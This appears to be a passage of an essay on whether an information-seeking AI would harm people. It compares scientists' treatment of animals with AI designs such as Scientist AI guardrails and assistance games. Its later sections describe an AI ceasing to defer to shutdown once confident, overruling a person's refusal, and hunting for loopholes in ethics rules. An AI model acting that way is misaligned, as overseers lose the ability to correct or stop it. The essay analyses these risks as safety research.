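The great auk also shows that people who value information don't always preserve the chance to learn more later. The collectors wanted specimens, and museums still have the skins and even the preserved organs of the last pair. Geneticists have recovered DNA from them. But hardly any naturalist had studied living great auks, so much of what we would like to know about their behaviour is lost for good.

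### The gorillas that recovered

The mountain gorilla is the best example I know of curiosity leading people to protect another species. In 1921 the American naturalist Carl Akeley went to the Virunga mountains in central Africa to shoot gorillas for a museum in New York. He came away wanting to protect them and helped persuade King Albert of Belgium, which then ruled the area, to create a national park there in 1925. Dian Fossey set up a research station in the same mountains in 1967 and later organised patrols against poachers.

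According to Deutschlandfunk's *Artenschutz* (2026), mountain gorillas numbered fewer than 620 in the 1980s and now number more than 1,000. Robbins and colleagues reported in 2011 that Virunga gorillas accustomed to people through visits by researchers or tourists had increased by about 4 per cent a year since 1967, while the others had declined by just under 1 per cent a year. Scientists' interest therefore helped to save these animals, as did the money that tourists pay to see them.

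Part of the difference comes from vets, who treat the gorillas for illness and free them from snares. Someone who wanted only to know how gorillas live undisturbed would leave the snare on. Akeley and Fossey came to the mountains out of curiosity, but they tried to protect the gorillas because they had grown to care about what happened to them.

The eastern lowland gorilla, a close relative of the mountain gorilla, has fared worse. Deutschlandfunk reports that poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict have reduced its numbers by about 60 per cent in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. There is no obvious reason to think it is much less interesting than the mountain gorilla.

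### Millions of mice and fish

Far more animals live in laboratories than scientists have saved in forests. The British government counts scientific procedures on living animals, while the European Commission counts animals when laboratories first use them. There is no official worldwide figure, but Katy Taylor and Laura Rego Alvarez published the most careful estimate in 2019.

| Area and year | Estimate | What it covers |
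|---|---|---|
| Great Britain, 2023 | 2.7 million | Procedures, including breeding genetically altered animals |
| EU and Norway, 2022 | 8.4 million | Animals used for the first time |
| World, 2015 | 80 million | Animals used in experiments |
| World, 2015 | 192 million | The same, plus animals killed for tissue, bred to maintain altered strains, or bred and killed unused |

Most of these animals are mice and fish. The figures for different areas aren't comparable, because one animal can undergo several procedures, and the European figure leaves out animals that laboratories breed and kill without using. The world estimate is much less reliable than the others, because Taylor and Rego Alvarez had official statistics for only 37 countries and estimated the rest from how much research each country published. The United States doesn't count most of its laboratory mice, rats and fish.

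Scientists feed laboratory mice and protect them from disease, partly because sick mice give unreliable results. They also keep the mice in small, nearly identical cages and kill most of them after the experiments. When nobody needs a particular strain, a laboratory can freeze its embryos or sperm and stop keeping live mice of that strain. This preserves the strain for future research and saves the expense of feeding the animals.

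### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The laboratory figures reflect practical aims as well as curiosity. Most of the people who infected chimpanzees with hepatitis wanted information that would help them develop a vaccine. Goodall's field study is much closer to curiosity for its own sake, and it was also much gentler. This gives Musk's view some support, because an AI that had no need to cure diseases would lack the usual reason for infecting its subjects.

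But scientists who mainly want to understand something can also be cruel. In the 1950s and 1960s, the American psychologist Harry Harlow took infant monkeys from their mothers to study how attachment develops, and he and his colleagues raised some of them in complete isolation for months. Goodall and Harlow both wanted to know how primates grow up, but they asked different questions and felt differently about their subjects, and curiosity didn't determine either. Alexander's fruit flies and rats are ordinary examples of how curious scientists treat animals that few people mind hurting.

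Human scientists also work under rules that other people made. According to *Invasive Research on Non-Human Primates*, American laboratories paid little attention to the welfare of their animals until Congress strengthened the law in 1985. Since then, committees that include non-scientists have had to review primate experiments, and researchers must check whether they could replace the animals, use fewer of them or treat them better. These rules would have made little difference if curiosity were enough to make scientists kind.

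The record suggests that curiosity gives people a reason to preserve a species while they can learn from it, and sometimes brings them close enough to an animal to start caring about it. Without sympathy or law, curiosity has seldom protected individual animals, and it has led people to kill them when dead specimens were enough for study.

An AI might have sympathy too. Language models learn from the writing of people who object to cruelty, and their developers train them to avoid harm. But people's sympathy for chimpanzees depends a lot on how much chimpanzees resemble us. The Institute of Medicine notes that chimpanzees' closeness to us makes them useful in research and also makes using them troubling. An AI could find people extremely useful to study without seeing any resemblance to itself in them.

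People have one large advantage over chimpanzees, which had no say in what humans came to value and could not appeal to lawmakers. People can object to how an AI treats them, and until it has power over them, they can still change its goals or decide not to build it.

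## Designs that pursue knowledge without treating people as mere data

Designers who want an AI to advance knowledge without experimenting on people have several options. They could leave out the drive to get information and keep only the ability to explain. They could build an AI that studies what people want in order to provide it. Or they could keep the drive but add other values or limits.

### An AI that explains without exploring

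Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, wants to build AI without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose "Scientist AI", modelled on an idealised scientist who wants to understand the world and not to change it. They argue that an AI is dangerous in the way they fear only if it has intelligence, ways of acting on the world and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and would do nothing except give probabilities.

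Scientist AI combines a world model, which produces theories of what causes what, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Like Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, it gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well, and it uses those weights to average the theories' predictions.

Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the data equally well, but the second takes 3 more bits to write down. The first is then 2³ = 8 times as probable, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the first implies that the drug is harmless and the second implies a 90 per cent chance of liver damage, Scientist AI puts the risk at 1/9 × 90 per cent = 10 per cent. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would put the risk at zero.

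An information-seeking AI could gain up to half a bit by finding out which theory is true, so it would have a reason to give people the drug and see what happened. Scientist AI would not. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain why in a paper from LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio founded. Their predictor, Q, learns from a fixed set of records, D. Training reduces a penalty, J, which is zero only if Q gives the probabilities that follow from those records:

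J(Q) = 0 if Q = P(· | D), and J(Q) > 0 otherwise

If the records imply a 10 per cent risk, a predictor that answers 10 per cent already has the lowest possible penalty. New data might change the right answer but couldn't lower the penalty. Developers can add new records and train another predictor later, but they don't reward the current one for bringing them about. More generally, they must not reward or select a predictor because of what happens after people act on its answers.

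The 2026 design also tries to prevent the predictor from picking up goals from human writing. It treats measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as something somebody said. For example, it records that the Flat Earth Society claimed the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, and the predictor works out separately whether the claim is true. Similarly, if a blogger wrote that she longed to know what octopuses think, the predictor would treat this as evidence about the blogger and would not learn to write as if it shared her longing.

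If the design works, the predictor won't harm people out of curiosity, because it has no goal of gaining information. The design therefore doesn't support Musk's plan to build an AI around that goal.

### Who decides which experiments to run

Science also needs experiments, so Bengio and colleagues propose a separate program that suggests experiments for humans to run or simulate, favoring those likely to provide more information. This means one part of the system again has the goal of gaining information without regard for people's welfare. The 2025 paper therefore has Scientist AI check the suggestions and block those that are dangerous or unethical.

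The 2026 paper gives a rule for a check of this kind, which it calls a guardrail. People first define the harm they want to avoid. The predictor estimates the probability of that harm if the system goes ahead (p₁) and if it doesn't (p₀), and the guardrail blocks the action if:

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

Here α is a threshold that people choose. If running an experiment would raise the risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the left side is about 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the experiment.

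The protection for people depends on how harm is defined, and the predictor doesn't supply that definition. If the designers counted only death and injury as harm, the guardrail would allow an experiment that humiliated people without injuring them. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably fully solve the problem of aligning AI with human values, but they think their guardrail can work with an imperfect definition.

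### Whether a predictor is already an agent

A system that only answers questions still affects the world when people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could therefore count as an agent that acts through its users. If its goal were long-run accuracy, it might try to make the world more predictable, as with the die glued to the table. Even without such a goal, it might have to choose between several predictions, each of which would come true if the system made it.

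Suppose a government publishes a forecast of whether a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 5 per cent, savers stay calm and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the forecast is 90 per cent, savers rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90 per cent. Both forecasts would be correct once published, so a predictor built only to be accurate could give either, and its choice would largely decide whether the bank survived.

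One reply in the 2025 paper is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That question has only one correct answer, though it may be a poor guide once people see it. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast. Ordinary code outside the predictor then chooses among the forecasts that would come true, using rules people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which would make it harder to carry out a long plan.

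This is a good reply to the worry that the predictor has its own motives, but the system around it can still be an agent, as Bengio and colleagues accept. Someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what a maximally curious agent would do next, carry out each answer and report the results back. That would turn a predictor with no curiosity into part of an information-seeking AI. The 2025 paper warns that users could convert Scientist AI into an agent in this way, and relies on guardrails, security and laws to stop them. The safety argument in the 2026 paper doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

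The results so far are theoretical. The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns predictors that would cause too much risk of a chosen harm even with the guardrail in place:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with about the same penalty, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

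Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot could seriously damage the mental health of 100 people only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). But a predictor that misunderstood one sign of distress might make the same mistake 10,000 times. Bengio and colleagues say that the number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but without independence the example gives much less reason to think that R is small.

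Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Experiments could show that R is too large, but couldn't prove that it is small enough. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. The 2025 paper says that researchers had tried its proposed methods of generating theories only on short theories about narrow subjects.

### An AI that learns what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, proposes a kind of AI that has a strong reason to learn about people. In this set-up, which researchers now call an assistance game, a person and an AI share a payoff that depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The AI is therefore uncertain about its own goal and has to learn it from what the person says and does.

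Suppose the AI could run a sleep experiment on a woman. The experiment is worth 10 to her if she would welcome it and −10 if she would hate it, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she would welcome it, going ahead without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks and she answers correctly, it runs the experiment only when she wants it, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Asking is worth 4 more than going ahead without asking.

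| Chance that she would welcome it | Go ahead without asking | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If U is what the experiment is worth to her, the gain from asking is:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

An AI that is unsure what a person wants can calculate the value of information about her wishes when it chooses between acting and doing nothing. That calculation gives it a reason to let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that she doesn't want what it is about to do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

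An information-seeking AI could learn the same facts about the woman, including how much she would hate the experiment, and run it anyway. In the assistance game, her wants are the AI's goal, so it has a reason to act on what it learns. Her wants also limit how it can gather information. A fatal brain scan might answer all its questions, but if she would value the scan at −1,000, learning about the sleep experiment couldn't justify it, because even a perfect answer is never worth more than 5.

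This design protects people through the AI's goal of giving them what they want. The AI values information only as a means to that goal, so it is not an example of an AI that seeks information for its own sake.

### What happens when the AI has finished learning

In the table, the AI gains less from asking as it becomes more certain, and nothing once it is sure. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In an article on the website Arbital, he argues that an AI that is uncertain about its goal would do even better to learn all it can about the goal by observing people than to let them correct it. After that, he says, it has no further reason to defer to them, even if they try to shut it down.

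The AI may stop deferring well before it is sure if it thinks people make mistakes. Suppose it believes that the woman gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If it is 90 per cent sure that she would welcome the experiment, following her answer is worth:

0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 8

Going ahead without asking is also worth 8. If the AI were any more confident, it would expect to do better by overruling her when she said no.

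Defenders of assistance games reply that this is how a good assistant should behave. If people mistakenly try to stop an AI that really knows what they want, they will be better off if it carries on. A parent doesn't let a toddler turn off the car's engine on a motorway. The AI defers less as it learns, so it would rely on people's corrections most when it knew least about them.

But an AI can be certain and wrong. Suppose its designers let it consider that people might care about health, money and comfort, but not privacy. If the woman refused to have a sensor in her bedroom, none of the AI's hypotheses would explain her refusal well. The AI might conclude that she had made a mistake and install the sensor for the sake of her health. In a 2018 paper, Ryan Carey gave examples in which programmers' errors in describing the possible goals remove an AI's reason to obey a shutdown command.

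Defenders say the remedy is to give the AI beliefs broad enough that it never rules out what people want, and to have it allow for people changing their minds. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues, including Russell, showed that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that sometimes disobeys can do better than one that follows every order. They also studied how a robot might detect that its model of people is wrong, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

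These measures would help, but Yudkowsky still seems right that the AI's uncertainty can't guarantee people will always be able to stop it, because it defers only while it believes it can learn something from their objections. Developers who want a reliable off switch need some other reason for the AI to respect it.

The objection is less damaging to the idea that such an AI would treat people well. An information-seeking AI has no further use for people once it has learned all it can from them, but an AI that has correctly learned what people want still has the goal of helping them get it. With the second AI, people's safety depends on whether what it learned is correct, not on whether it has more to learn.

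### Limits like those of research ethics

Developers who want an AI to value knowledge for its own sake could also give it direct concern for people or limits on what it may do to them. Those limits could be modeled on the rules that govern human scientists. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires voluntary consent and lets people leave an experiment. It also forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when the doctors running them are also subjects.

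Suppose an AI could run one of four studies, and we assign each study invented numbers for how much the AI would learn and how much it would harm each participant.

| Study | Information gain | Harm | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching volunteers sleep | 10 bits | 0 | Yes |
| Giving volunteers a cold | 60 bits | 3 | Yes |
| Secretly waking people every night | 80 bits | 4 | No |
| Giving volunteers a deadly virus | 500 bits | 100 | Yes |

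An AI that wanted only information would choose the virus. Requiring consent wouldn't change that, since some people had volunteered. If the AI could cause no more than 5 units of harm but didn't need consent, it would secretly wake people. If it needed consent and also had to stay within the harm limit, it would give volunteers a cold.

Concern for welfare alone never leads to that choice in this example, since an AI can care a great deal about how people fare without caring whether they agreed to what it does. If the AI subtracts λ bits for each unit of harm, it chooses the virus when λ is below about 4.4 and secretly wakes people when λ is between 4.4 and 17.5. Above 17.5, it only watches volunteers sleep.

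From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, without telling them what they had. To see how the disease developed without treatment, it kept penicillin from them even after the drug became the standard cure. Requiring the men's informed consent would have made the study nearly impossible, and researchers who cared enough about them would have given them the drug.

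Requiring consent and ethics review makes the AI give up information, so it couldn't derive these limits from a goal of acquiring information. An AI with no other goal would treat an ethics committee as an obstacle and might look for loopholes in the committee's rules. A sufficiently persuasive AI could also talk people into almost anything and record their consent. Developers would have to make the AI value these limits for their own sake, or keep the power to enforce them.

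Research ethics also mainly protects people who take part in research. If an AI covered the world's farmland with telescopes, people would starve, but consent rules would not protect them because they would not be research subjects. A design would therefore need to combine limits on experiments with a much broader limit on harm, or with concern for people whether or not they are research subjects.

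### Truth, curiosity and beauty

On a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath in late 2025, Musk added beauty to his original formula of truth and curiosity, calling the three the most important things for AI. He said that forcing an AI to believe things that aren't true could drive it insane, and that an AI should have some appreciation of beauty.

Giving an AI the goal of truth could protect people a little if that goal includes honesty towards them. An AI that never deceived anyone couldn't get consent by lying about the risks of an experiment. But it could still run the experiment without asking and publish accurate results.

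Valuing beauty might make more difference. An AI that found forests and cities beautiful would have a reason not to cover them with machinery, and it would probably dislike vats of fingers. But people pin butterflies because they find them beautiful, and a painting of a battle can be beautiful even though it shows soldiers in agony. An AI with a taste for beauty might keep only the people it found attractive, or replace everyone with something it liked better.

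The welfare-indifference argument still applies to an AI that values truth, interest and beauty together. If two towns offer equal amounts of all three, the AI has no reason to prefer the one where people are happy. Musk could avoid this by counting kindness as a form of beauty and cruelty as ugly, however it looked. But developers would then have to get the AI to value kindness, which they would have had to do even without the other values.
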